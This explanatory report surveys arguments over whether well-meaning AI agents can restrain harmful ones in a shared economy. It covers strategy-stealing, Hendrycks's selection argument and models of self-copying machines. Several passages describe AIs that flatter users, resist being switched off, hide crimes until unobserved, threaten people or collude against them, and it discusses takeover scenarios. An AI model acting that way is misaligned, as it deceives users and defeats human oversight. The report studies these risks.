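# Can good and bad AI agents share an economy, and would that make AI safer?

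## What the question asks, and the terms it uses

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as buying, selling, negotiating or writing code. Rival companies now offer agents to the public, and these agents meet in the same shops, booking sites and payment networks. Most will serve their owners, though some may also consider strangers' interests, and criminals will use others to steal. Researchers disagree about whether good agents can survive alongside harmful ones, whether they would keep the harmful ones in check, and whether competition among the companies that build agents makes AI safer.

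### One market, three agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes two personal assistants that try to book the same holiday room for the same date through a third agent. They bid against each other, and the one that gives way can collect a payment to spend later on something its user needs more. Now suppose a seaside town has a few rooms left for an August weekend, and three agents with quite different aims turn up.

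The loyal agent works for one traveller and ignores everyone else. It places free holds on four rooms and spends two days comparing them before booking the best, while other travellers can't find a room in the town. The altruistic agent also books for a traveller, but it gives some weight to the other people its choice affects. When a wheelchair user needs the last ground-floor room, it books one upstairs. The fraudulent agent advertises a flat that does not exist and keeps the deposits.

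The loyal agent and the altruistic agent differ in *w*, the weight they put on other people. An agent acts when *g* − *wh* is above zero, where *g* is the gain to its user and *h* is the harm to everybody else. Suppose the ground-floor room is worth £40 more to the agent's user than the one upstairs, while losing it would cost the wheelchair user £100. The loyal agent has *w* = 0, so it takes the room. An agent with *w* = 0.5 leaves it, because 40 − 0.5 × 100 is negative. Any weight above 0.4 would give the same result, so an altruistic agent need not give strangers the same weight as its user.

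The fraudulent agent also has *w* = 0. Like the loyal agent, it seeks gain for its owner, and it differs only in its means. So motive and effect need separate words. A self-interested agent acts only for its own gain or its owner's, whatever the effect on others. An altruistic agent accepts a loss to itself or its owner in order to benefit others. "Good" and "bad" describe an agent's effect on people. A self-interested agent that fills a hotelier's empty room at a fair price is good. An altruistic agent can be bad, for example by giving up its room to a wheelchair user whom a ticket tout has invented.

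The case of the four held rooms is awkward because nobody broke a rule and the user got what an agent is supposed to deliver. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (Yang and Zhai, 2025) describes the same problem in everyday uses such as polishing a CV or getting scarce event tickets, where an agent that helps its user may put rivals for the same job or seat at a disadvantage. The vocabulary is also unsettled. The paper calls an agent "altruistic" when it serves human needs rather than its own survival, with its output benefiting its owner, so the agent that held the four rooms is altruistic by that definition but self-interested by the one above.

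A loyal agent may be loyal to its corporate owner rather than its user. Max von Thun argues in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* that users cannot know whose interests an agent serves. An agent that steered travellers towards whichever hotel paid its owner a commission would still be self-interested, but on its owner's behalf, and its own user would be among the people it harmed.

Even an AI agent's maker may not know what goals it has. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the difficulty to writing a contract: no designer can specify in advance what the system should do in every situation, and training leaves its goals opaque. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write insecure code. When a user later described trouble with a spouse, the model suggested hiring an assassin. Alignment is the degree to which an AI pursues what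 the people responsible for it intend. An aligned agent can still be bad, because one that commits fraud exactly as its criminal owner intends is perfectly aligned.

### Two kinds of economy

In this report, a self-interested economy is one where agents exchange for their own gain, and an altruistic economy is one where they produce to benefit others. Neither phrase has a settled meaning.

Exchange for gain can serve people very well. Hadfield and Koh cite a foundational theorem of modern economics, which says that competitive markets of rational, self-interested traders reach a Pareto efficient outcome, meaning that nobody can gain more unless somebody else loses. The theorem does not address fairness. It also assumes that sellers deliver what they sold and that trades impose no unpaid costs on outsiders. The fake flat violates the assumption about delivery, and the free holds violate the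 one about outsiders.

People already run altruistic economies of a sort inside commercial ones. Programmers publish open-source software under licences that let anyone use, change and copy it. Charities use donations to provide food and medicine to people who could not pay for them. Villagers who share a pasture or an irrigation channel as a commons limit what each of them takes so that it lasts. The motives in all of these are mixed. Companies pay many open-source programmers because their own products depend on the code, and a herder may limit grazing mainly because the neighbours are watching. These economies also depend on the market around them, since donors have to earn the money they give. A community of AI agents that repaired free software for anyone who asked would depend on it too, because someone would have to pay for the chips and electricity.

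### Origin and permeability

Tomašev and colleagues sort agent economies by two other properties, origin and permeability, neither of which concerns motive. Origin is how the economy came to exist. People may build one on purpose, for instance to run experiments safely, or one may arise spontaneously as firms and households adopt agents for their own reasons. Permeability is how much events in the agent economy can affect the human economy, and vice versa.

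How much a bad agent matters depends on how permeable the economy is. If agents traded rooms in tokens that nobody could turn into money, an agent that booked a fake flat would lose its tokens, but people would lose nothing. Nobody would want such a market for long, though, because people book rooms to sleep in them, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that a fully sealed agent economy would be useless. At the other extreme, an economy that is both spontaneous and fully permeable is just AI agents taking part in the ordinary human economy.

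They think we are heading for something close to that unless somebody changes course. They worry mainly about speed. Automated trading programs are usually thought to have set off the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden and severe market collapse, and a similar crash in a permeable agent economy could spread to everybody else's finances before anyone had time to react. They propose various designs for safer markets, but they also recognize that the default is hard to change, because permeability results from many people's choices and no single company or government controls it.

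### What agents do in late 2026

The default has started to arrive on a small scale. By the end of November 2026, six large companies offered personal agents. Von Thun lists Meta's Muse, OpenAI's dots, Anthropic's Duet, SpaceX's Grok Bot, Google's Gemini Spark and Microsoft's Copilot, and says that such agents quickly went from struggling with browser links to buying products, sending emails and making reservations. Muse, which launched on 8 September, can pay with a single-use card from Link, a digital wallet owned by the payments company Stripe.

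Inc. Russia (2026) reported from Stripe's figures that spending by agents through Link rose almost 80-fold between early September and mid-November. Flights, hotels and other travel made up more than 40% of this spending in the latest week on record, so the market in holiday rooms is not far-fetched. But Stripe has not published the sums, and an 80-fold rise from almost nothing may still be very little. Uber's figures, in the same article, give a better sense of scale. In the last week of October, about 500 of its roughly 320 million rides and orders came through AI agents, or about one in 640,000.

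Coin-Turk's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı* reports that on Black Friday, 27 November, the fraud-prevention company Accertify found agents placing orders at 55% of the retailers it examined, but making well under 1% of all purchases. Stripe saw agents spend 95% more that day than on the Friday before. That was a smaller rise than in US online retail as a whole, which more than tripled between the same two Fridays, from $3.8 billion to $13.1 billion, according to Adobe.

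Some published figures are much larger. TechRadar's *Black Friday 2026 could be the biggest shopping week ever seen* (2026) reports a forecast from Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, that AI agents could account for about a fifth of Black Friday sales, or $75.8 billion. That presumably counts every sale in which an AI tool played some part, such as finding the product. In KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*, Caila Schwartz of Salesforce says that only about 8% of shoppers have ever let an agent buy for them, and that most use the tools for research and finding deals.

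People also still oversee agents' purchases. Exame's *Compras feitas por agentes de IA crescem 38 vezes em um mês* (2026) reports that, as of October, users of Link had to approve each payment an agent proposed, and a setting to let the agent spend freely within a budget was still only planned. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites a survey by Okta, a company that sells identity-checking software, in which 67% of consumers said they were unlikely to let an agent complete a purchase without review. Agents' payments on blockchains are more numerous but involve less money. Coin-Turk reports 68.3 million such payments in the third quarter, worth $3.7 million in total, or about five cents each.

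Fraud has already occurred. Arvinte (2026), in *Roboții AI încep să facă plăți cu cardul*, summarizes a Wall Street Journal report in which payments executives describe agents buying from fake shops that never deliver. The fraudsters in those cases may well be people rather than agents, but agents are now doing the buying.

Meanwhile, individual companies are settling how permeable the agent economy will be by deciding which agents to admit. In September Amazon barred Meta's agent, Muse, from its shop. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and put customers' data at risk, as Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* reports, while Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. A recent court ruling had weakened Amazon's case under federal anti-hacking law, though Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*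 notes that Amazon could still sue over its terms of service. The bank JPMorgan Chase blocks agents that try to pay with card details their users have typed in, and United Airlines has said it will keep AI assistants out of its booking systems. Walmart admits agents, and customers there can cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200. The firms that block agents are protecting their own business, and some of their restrictions will keep out honest agents as well as dishonest ones.

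### Three questions

Can both kinds of agent last? If the seaside town described earlier has 40 rooms and 30 travellers, there is space for everyone. But if the first ten agents to arrive hold four rooms each, the other twenty travellers find none available. Holding spare rooms is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all do so. An altruistic agent that holds one room at a time will sometimes lose out, and its user may switch to a pushier product. Selection is the process by which the agents that people copy, buy or fund most become a larger share of all agents, and here it seems to favour the pushy ones. Altruists would have a better chance if they dealt mainly with each other. Assortment is their tendency to meet and trade with other altruists more often than they would by chance.

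Altruists might survive in one part of the market without protecting anybody outside it, so whether they can restrain bad agents is a separate question. One way to apply pressure is to be a conditional cooperator, an agent that cooperates only with those who cooperate. It might, for example, pass on news of vacancies only to agents that release their spare holds. That could work on the loyal agent, which has something to lose. The fraudulent agent needs nobody's cooperation beyond the deposit, so stopping it depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much a defender must spend to stop an attacker who spends a given amount. If a fake listing costs a penny to write and a pound to expose, honest agents need a hundred times the fraudster's budget.

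Developers, meaning the companies and laboratories that train AI models and not the agents that run on those models, also compete with each other. Making an AI system safe takes money or time, or reduces its performance. This is its safety cost, which people in the field often call the alignment tax. A developer that accepts this cost may fall behind one that does not, or it may win customers who have been harmed by a careless competitor. Competition could also leave the world with many agents of similar strength instead of one that nobody can resist, and people disagree about whether that would be safer.

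Researchers disagreed about this question long before AI agents existed. Stuart Armstrong's *The Evil AI Overlord List* (2012), a post on the web forum LessWrong, gave joking advice to a world-destroying AI. A couple of years later, a reader commented that an "ecology" of superintelligences with conflicting goals would be more interesting than a single evil one. Armstrong replied that he and his colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, could not agree whether such an ecology would make good AIs behave badly or bad ones behave well. He added that their positions matched their political opinions on free markets and competition, so the split was "probably not informative". The reader asked how many supporters of markets could state the best case against them, and how many opponents could state the best case in favour.

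## The view that well-meaning AIs will keep harmful ones in check

Some technologists and researchers think that a world with many AIs would largely police itself. Most people don't want to hurt anyone, so if most people have capable AIs, those AIs should outmatch the few that criminals run or that go wrong on their own. People who hold this view disagree about what would restrain the harmful AIs. Some point to the greater number of good AIs, some to specialised defenders or rewards for informers, and some to good AIs owning more of the economy.

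### Many AIs against a few bad actors

The best-known version comes from OpenAI, which was founded in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) described AI as "an extension of individual human wills" that should be spread as broadly and evenly as possible. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published the next day, quoted that sentence as ending "as is possible safely", but the word "safely" is not in the sentence on OpenAI's page today.

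The journalist Steven Levy asked OpenAI's co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whether free AI would also help a "Dr. Evil". *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) quotes Altman's answer that society keeps dangerous people in check because most people are good, and that in the same way "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He feared a single AI far more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it. Musk told Levy that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI" (quoted in Greenspun, *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, 2023).

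Suppose each AI independently has a 10% chance of turning out harmful. Having ten AIs instead of one raises the chance that at least one is harmful from 10% to 65%, but lowers the chance that all of them are harmful from 10% to one in ten billion. Ten AIs are therefore safer than one only if the good ones can contain the bad ones and the AIs don't all share the same fault.

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, objected within a week. He thought Dr. Evil was the wrong worry, since anybody who could control the first superintelligent AI would already have done better than we had a right to expect. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is sure it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the tests to finish first. Dr. Amoral would win a fair race, but Alexander had hoped the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give him a lead. If Dr. Good publishes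 his work, though, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch on his own AI while Dr. Good is still testing. The most careless developer in the world would then finish first, before there were any good AIs to stop his.

The objection depends on how fast AI improves and how hard it is to control. Alexander worried about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI as smart as a cow on 1 January has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, by 1 February. It would then hardly matter who had been given an AI, because soon nobody would control any of them. He accepted that if progress was slow and control was easy, there would probably be many roughly equal AIs, and that OpenAI's plan would make sense.

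Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, granted much of this in a message that Willison (2024) reproduced. He wrote that if there was a hard takeoff and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would make it easier for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build an unsafe one. He proposed that OpenAI become less open as it got closer to building AI, and share the benefits instead of the science. He still favoured openness in the short term, partly because it helped with recruitment. In 2023, Greenspun asked a friend at OpenAI whether he could download the source code, and the friend laughed. Secrecy keeps the science from Dr. Amoral, but it also gives up the part of the plan in which ordinary people own the AIs that protect them.

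Alexander has since withdrawn part of his objection too. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 post on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, he explains that he and other critics had expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak. They didn't know how much would depend on computing power and training. Someone who downloads a finished model can use it but can't improve on it as a leading laboratory could, so Dr. Amoral would no longer catch up with Dr. Good in an afternoon.

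### A specialist against a generalist

Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, suggested a different defence in a post reproduced in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016). If someone built a malevolent general AI, other people could build a narrow AI solely to destroy it. Given the same computing power, the narrow AI should win, because its opponent would also have to spend resources on taking over the world. LeCun pointed out that a $30 toy can already beat you at chess. He labelled the post "not being really serious", so it would be unfair to treat it as a worked-out plan.

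The idea has some merit, but a chess program wins partly because its opponent has to play chess, whereas a general AI could choose a task that a narrow program wasn't built for. In the seaside town from the previous section, a program built only to spot fake flats wouldn't help against a fraudster who switched to fake taxi bookings. A general AI could also build narrow programs of its own to attack with.

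Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did not address the duel because of the label LeCun had given it, but he replied to the rest of the post. LeCun had said that any risk was decades away. Muehlhauser answered that this was probably right and that people worried about AI had been saying so all along. LeCun had also said that an AI would have to be designed to be malevolent before it could take over the world. Muehlhauser replied that he knew of nobody who was worried about malevolence, and that the concern was about AIs that harm people as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that a system told to optimise a few variables will often push other variables, including ones that people care about, to extreme values.

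This reply is also a problem for the idea that good AIs will stop bad ones, because a defender has to recognise its target. It might not recognise an agent like the one that held four hotel rooms, which had no malice. LeCun has not conceded the point. In 2023 he wrote that AIs would have to be specifically designed to dominate people, and that developers would obviously design them not to. The insecure-code experiment that Hadfield and Koh cite counts against his claim, since nobody designed that model to recommend an assassin.

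### Rivals that report each other, and cheaper defences

In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, a 2023 WIRED essay, David Brin, a science-fiction author and physicist by training, argues that only rivalry has ever restrained powerful people, as when lawyers check other lawyers and companies check other companies. He would do the same with AIs and "sic them on each other" rather than rely on their being good, because he expects human regulators will soon be too slow to catch an AI that cheats.

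Well-meaning AIs can keep harmful ones in check only if AIs are separate individuals that others can identify and punish. Brin rejects three better-known pictures of the future: a few companies running all the AIs, which he compares to feudalism; AIs that copy themselves everywhere, which would be chaos; and a single AI that rules as a despot. He proposes that every AI above a certain level of ability should keep a "soul kernel", a sort of driving licence stored in one particular piece of computer memory, even if most of the AI runs elsewhere. Anyone could check the kernel before doing business with the AI. A less capable AI would need a registered one to vouch for it. AIs that exposed bad behaviour would earn more memory, processing power or access to physical resources.

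In the seaside town, travellers' agents would refuse to pay a deposit to an unregistered landlord, and a rival agent would earn a reward for exposing the fake flat. A self-interested agent could do this job as well as an altruistic one. But it might earn more by taking a share of the deposits and keeping quiet, so the reward would have to be larger than that share. Brin's proposal also requires the AIs to be roughly equal in strength, or the weaker ones could not hold the strongest to account. He writes, "I don't know that it will work", and admits that a purely digital ID could be faked. He leaves the trial procedure for others to design.

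Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, would rather make defence easier for everyone. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he called this "d/acc", where "d" can stand for defensive or decentralised and "acc" for acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air, software that is harder to hack, and tools that help people judge what they read online. These defences don't need a world authority, which might itself become the danger. In the seaside town, this would mean trying to make fake listings easier to expose, which would help even if good agents never outnumbered bad ones.

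### One ruling AI or many

In *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation, Jialin Wu (2022) asks whether people would be better off under one ruling AI or several competing ones. Wu compares the two arrangements in a worst case, a best case and a mixed case, and prefers competition in all three.

In the worst case, no AI cares about people. If a single AI ruled, it could exterminate us whenever we got in its way. Competing AIs might not let that happen, because one of them might calculate that our extinction would help its rivals more than itself. Wu quotes a Chinese proverb in which a fisherman profits from a fight between a snipe and a clam.

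In the best case, every AI wants to help, but helpful AIs can still misunderstand us. An AI told to make people happy might keep everybody on drugs. If power was divided, other AIs could punish it or repair the damage, but nothing could correct it if it ruled alone. In the mixed case, some AIs support people and others oppose them, so people can join forces with their supporters. If a single AI ruled, people could only hope that it gave their interests enough weight.

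Wu also argues that one AI won't necessarily defeat all the others. If one tried, its rivals would only have to resist it, which usually takes less time than conquering everyone else. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb did not explode until 1945, and even then the United States did not gain control of the world.

The argument has two weaknesses. Wu defines competition as a situation where no AI can destroy or control the others, which excludes much of the danger. Wu also compares one AI with many within each case, without asking whether competition makes the worst case more likely. Someone who thinks rivalry would produce worse AIs could accept all three comparisons and still prefer a single AI. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard calls the choice between one system and several "a real dilemma" and leaves it open. A single system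 would have absolute power over humanity, which somebody would be tempted to abuse. But nobody can predict how several superintelligent systems would interact, and their competition could end very badly for at least some people.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives the most careful version of this view in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The title alludes to a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a winning strategy in such a game, because the first player could make any move and then use the same strategy.

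Christiano assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an equivalent strategy that would give them about as much influence. That influence must also be flexible, so that people can decide later how to use it, because we don't yet know what we want in the long run. For example, if an unaligned AI gets rich by trading shares, an aligned AI can make the same trades and give its owners the money.

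Suppose aligned AIs and their owners start with 90% of the world's resources and unaligned AIs with 10%. The aligned side then amounts to nine groups, each as large as the unaligned side. If every group can copy whatever the unaligned side does, all ten should do equally well, so the aligned side keeps its 90%. Christiano takes this symmetry argument from the researcher Jessica Taylor and uses a split of 99 to 1. Copying works only for the majority, because a small group could not copy a strategy that needs a large one. If an unaligned AI dealt mainly with others that share its goals, the aligned side could do the same, since it has more partners to choose from.

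Growth does not change the result so long as both sides grow equally fast. At 5% a year, 90 units become about 147 after ten years and 10 become about 16, which is still 90 to 10. Now let the unaligned side grow at 6%, perhaps because it avoids a safety cost that takes a sixth of the other side's growth. After *t* years the ratio of aligned to unaligned resources is

9 × (1.05 / 1.06)^*t*

The unaligned share rises from 10% to about 15% after 50 years, 22% after 100, and half after about 232. An economy run by AIs might grow much faster. If the aligned side grew by 50% a year and the unaligned side by 60%, the two would be level after about 34 years.

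The aligned side would still get richer in the meantime. At 5% a year, its resources multiply more than 130-fold in a century, so its falling share matters mainly where the two sides compete for something limited, such as land or political control. Christiano points out that besides copying a minority, a majority can stop it from doing something bad. In this example, an annual levy of just under 1% on the unaligned side's holdings would cancel its advantage, though somebody would have to know which AIs to tax and be able to collect from them.

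### Where copying fails

Christiano says that the assumption "isn't really true", though he thinks it is close enough to the truth to be useful. He lists eleven ways in which it could fail:

1. People may not know how to align powerful AI. If every smart AI wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would help only those who wanted paperclips. Christiano considers this the most important failure.
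2. Values change between generations. A 16th-century noble with precise wishes for the future had no good way to make his descendants share them. This worries Christiano much less, because later generations may be wiser.
3. Institutions can have goals of their own. If organisations that chase short-term measures are more effective, their values will gain ground even if nobody holds them.
4. People are fragile. An AI that doesn't need living humans can threaten to release a plague, and an AI that is trying to keep us alive can't make an equivalent threat.
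5. People are open to persuasion. If an AI does whatever Paul wants, an attacker can redirect it by changing what Paul wants.
6. Some ideas are easier to sell than others. A simple ideology may spread faster than subtle values, whoever is doing the persuading.
7. A minority can use threats. If 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, the other 99% have nothing similar to copy. Christiano has no strong view on how serious this is, but says that it could be "a big deal".
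8. Reckless agents can take risks that cautious ones can't. He doubts that this matters much, because it seems easier to cause extinction deliberately than by accident.
9. AIs with simple, explicit goals may find it easier to merge their plans than people do. He thinks that people could manage well enough by sharing the proceeds of joint projects or drawing lots for control of them.
10. Civilisations like ours may exist inside simulations, which might change the best strategy in ways that he finds hard to predict.
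11. People want other things besides influence over the future. If they spend only a tenth of their resources on it, an AI that starts with 1% and spends everything could end up with nearly 10% of the influence.

The last of these is much worse when the split is 90 to 10. If the aligned side invests a tenth of its 90 units while the unaligned side invests all 10, the majority invests only 9 units and loses its lead. Christiano calls this a one-time advantage that the majority might recover, for instance by taxing savers, but here it would have to do so after becoming the smaller investor.

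Wei Dai raised a deeper objection in comments on the post. He argued that an AI that defers to its user will also defer to the user's mistakes, and that one common mistake is not understanding a subtle strategy well enough to want to copy it, a handicap an unaligned AI doesn't have. Christiano replied that the user would ask the AI to gain influence that the user could control later, and the AI would work out how, rather than wait for orders such as "start a car company". Dai answered that this request was much broader than the narrow, short-term wishes Christiano had described in earlier work when arguing that such AIs would be safe.

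Another commenter agreed that people would probably keep 99% of resources if they had solved alignment, already held 99% and weren't fighting each other. The commenter was less sure how people would reach that position, because the usual fear is that developers fail to solve alignment and release their AIs anyway. Twenty-three forum readers estimated the probability that strategy-stealing is a good enough approximation to act on, and 18 of them put it below 50%. The respondents were volunteers on a site for people worried about AI, so the poll is weak evidence of what researchers in general think.

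### Who holds the view in 2025 and 2026

Buterin renewed his case for defensive technology in January 2025, but he no longer relied on it alone. As a last resort, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two.

Brin still thinks that AIs can restrain each other. He repeated the argument in January 2026 in a contribution to Imagining the Digital Future, a research project at Elon University, and published a book on AI, *AIlien Minds* (2026), in March. In *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), a Techstrong TV interview about the book, he called for every agent to have a unique digital licence and for "white hat" AIs to fight bad actors on our behalf.

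Supporters of open-weights AI models, which anyone can download and run, still make the founders' argument of 2015. They argue that criminals will get hold of open models regardless of the law, and that honest people can use them for defence. According to Astral Codex Ten, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Intel, Amazon, Meta, Hugging Face and more than a hundred other firms signed an open letter in 2026 supporting such models. The signatories may also have commercial reasons, since Nvidia sells the chips that the models run on. Anthropic did not sign. It said it supported open models without dangerous capabilities, but the industry expects open models to be dangerously good at hacking within a year.

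Alexander is now neutral. He estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones, so if the closed models were aligned, they would have half a year to warn people and prepare defences. But he doesn't think anybody yet knows how to align them. He also expects criminals to use open models for hacking, and governments to ban those models after the first serious attacks. He writes that he would be shocked if the defenders prevented even a small disaster, but he thinks they should have the chance to try.

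## The view that competition favours selfish AIs

In Christiano's example, aligned AIs keep their 90% of the world's resources only if both sides grow equally fast. Some researchers expect the unaligned side to grow faster, because they think an agent that deceives people, breaks rules or puts its own spread first will beat one that doesn't. Each round of competition would then leave fewer scrupulous agents than the last, and a developer that built generous AIs would be adding to a shrinking minority.

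### Hendrycks's argument

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks gives the best-known version of this view in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues from two premises: natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and it may become the main force that shapes AI.

He takes his conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes. Web browsers, for example, evolved in much the same way when users left Internet Explorer for Chrome and Microsoft built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome.

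AI agents seem to meet all three conditions. They vary because their owners want different things. For example, one firm may tell its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. New agents resemble old ones because developers reuse code, data and training methods, and copy their rivals' successful products. Customers adopt some agents much more than others.

Hendrycks worries that competition will favour selfish AIs because some of the traits that help an AI spread are bad for people. An AI can spread by being useful, but also by only seeming useful, for instance by telling users what they want to hear. A firm will hesitate to switch off an AI that runs half its operations, so an AI that makes itself hard to remove will last longer. An agent with weak scruples also has more options, because it can behave exactly like a law-abiding agent until it has a chance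 to profit from a crime without anyone noticing.

Hendrycks refers to an equation by George Price that describes how selection changes a population. Let *z* be the weight that an agent puts on other people and *c* the number of copies it leaves. If the copies are exact, then after one round

change in average *z* = Cov(*c*, *z*) / average *c*

The covariance is negative if agents that care more about others leave fewer copies. Suppose half the agents have *z* = 0.5 and leave 0.9 copies each, while the other half have *z* = 0 and leave 1.1. The average *z* then falls from 0.25 to 0.225 in one round.

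Small advantages compound. A type of agent that starts with 1% of the market and spreads 1% faster per period than the rest will have half the market after about 462 periods, or about 48 if it spreads 10% faster. Hendrycks stresses that the number of generations matters more than the number of years. At 25 years per human generation, 462 periods would take more than 11,000 years, but with weekly software updates they would take about nine years.

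He concludes that careful developers can't solve the problem alone, because even if some of them build altruistic AIs, others will build less altruistic AIs that will displace the altruistic ones.

Much depends on what "selfish" means. In a set of slides, Hendrycks (2024) defines it as "egoistic+nepotistic", so an AI that was generous to other AIs but indifferent to people would count as selfish. The definition doesn't require any intent to harm. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an ant climb a blade of grass where a cow will eat it, but feels no malice toward the ant. Hendrycks even counts an AI as selfish if it puts somebody out of work, although the AI may not know what a human is.

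This definition of "selfish" is broader than "self-interested" as defined earlier, and it makes the conclusion easier to reach. If behaviour is selfish whenever it helps an AI to spread, then a translation program that people recommend to their friends is selfish too. We need to know how often AIs will spread by harming people and how often by serving them. Hendrycks gives many examples of harm but doesn't estimate how common it would be.

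### Why natural altruism might leave people out

Animals do help each other. Vampire bats, for example, regurgitate blood for group members that have failed to feed. Hendrycks reviews the main explanations of such behaviour and argues that the mechanisms they describe would at best make AIs kind to one another.

One explanation for why animals help each other is reciprocity: they help those who may return the favour, or help to gain a reputation for being helpful. But this would give AIs a reason to help people only while people have something to offer. We rarely cooperate with ravens, and Hendrycks thinks that very capable AIs would have as little use for us. Another explanation is kinship. Selection can favour helping a relative if their relatedness is greater than the helper's loss divided by the relative's gain, but AIs are hardly related to us. We are much more closely related to cows,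 and Hendrycks notes that we wouldn't like AIs to treat us as we treat cows.

Altruism may also spread because groups of altruists defeat other groups. But once people added nothing to a group they shared with AIs, a group made up only of AIs would do better. Competition between groups can also make their members hostile to outsiders, as it has in chimpanzees.

Hendrycks doubts that we should rely on AIs working out for themselves that they should treat us well. He says this would protect us only if there are moral truths that reason can discover, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them. An AI that decided to maximise pleasure, for example, might replace people with digital minds that needed less space and energy.

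His point about reciprocity applies to a later period than ours. Today's agents depend on people for their customers, electricity and chips, so they would lose a lot by driving people away. They would have to become much more independent before we were in the position of ravens.

Hendrycks proposes several remedies but doesn't rely on any one of them alone. Developers could train AIs to follow the result of a simulated parliament in which rival moral theories have delegates. They could also add an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks immoral actions, and use AIs to inspect other AIs for hidden plans. Governments could regulate AI as strictly as they regulate aviation. He would also deny AIs rights for several decades, so that people remain free to decide which AIs survive.

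He also wants an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AIs and people that would oppose any AI trying to dominate. This is close to Altman's hope that many good AIs will stop the occasional bad one, and Hendrycks thinks it may be our best defence against selfish AIs. But it would fail if one AI became stronger than all the rest combined, and it would be catastrophic if the members colluded against people. His most ambitious proposal is for companies and countries to cooperate until the competition goes away. The other remedies could make an AI less competitive, and selection would then work against them too.

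### A market in machines that copy themselves

The economist Tyler Cowen complained in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) that Hendrycks had offered only verbal arguments, although economics and evolutionary biology are both full of formal models. Ely and Szentes (2024) provide a model in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*. They cite Hendrycks but ask a different question. Their machines work for profit-seeking firms that people own, rather than competing with people.

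Each firm runs one machine. A machine that uses *e* units of electricity produces *f*(*e*) units of output, which can be consumption goods or new machines. Machines need replacing every period, and the total supply of electricity is fixed. The software in each machine has a parameter *h*. The first *h* units of output go into new machines and the rest into consumption goods. Every new machine carries an exact copy of the software in the machine that made it.

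People do best when *h* = 1, so that each machine replaces itself once and the rest of its output is consumption goods. As an illustration that is not in Ely and Szentes, suppose *f*(*e*) = 4*e*/(1 + *e*) and there are 100 units of electricity. The best arrangement for people is 100 machines with one unit of electricity each. Each machine produces two units of output, one new machine and one consumption good, so people get 100 consumption goods.

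Now suppose a software error creates a few machines with *h* = 1.1. With the same electricity, each makes 1.1 copies of itself and only 0.9 goods. Their numbers grow by 10% a period, the same rate that took a type of agent from 1% to half in 48 periods. As they multiply, there is less electricity for each machine. If every machine puts copying first, 300 of them end up sharing the 100 units of electricity. Each can then produce only one unit of output, its own replacement, so people get nothing even though total output has risen from 200 to 300.

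Whether this happens depends on what buyers can see. Ely and Szentes look for market equilibria, in which firms maximise profit and supply equals demand for everything. They then check whether each equilibrium is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few machines with altered software can't outgrow the normal ones.

If buyers can read *h* exactly, every equilibrium gives people as many goods as possible, and by Theorem 1 at least some of these equilibria are stable. This result depends on prices. Suppose that nobody will pay anything for a machine with *h* above 1. In the example, a unit of electricity costs the same as one consumption good, so the owner of an *h* = 1.1 machine would earn 0.9 from goods and nothing from the copies, but owe 1 for power, and would therefore switch it off. But if buyers could read the software and still paid the same price for every machine, the altered one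 would be just as profitable as the others and would spread.

Theorem 2 covers the case where buyers can't observe *h* at all. Every machine then sells at the same price and receives the same electricity, so any machine with *h* above 1 can invade the good equilibrium. In the only stable equilibrium, machines make only machines. It is stable because no machine has enough power to make more than one copy of itself.

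### Why almost perfect inspection fails

Real buyers would probably know something about a machine, but not everything. In the third version of the model, they see a reading equal to the number of copies a machine made plus a random error between −*a* and *a*. A normal machine makes one copy, so its reading can fall anywhere from 1 − *a* to 1 + *a*. Buyers expect machines to be normal, so they attribute any difference from one within that range to error and pay the same price.

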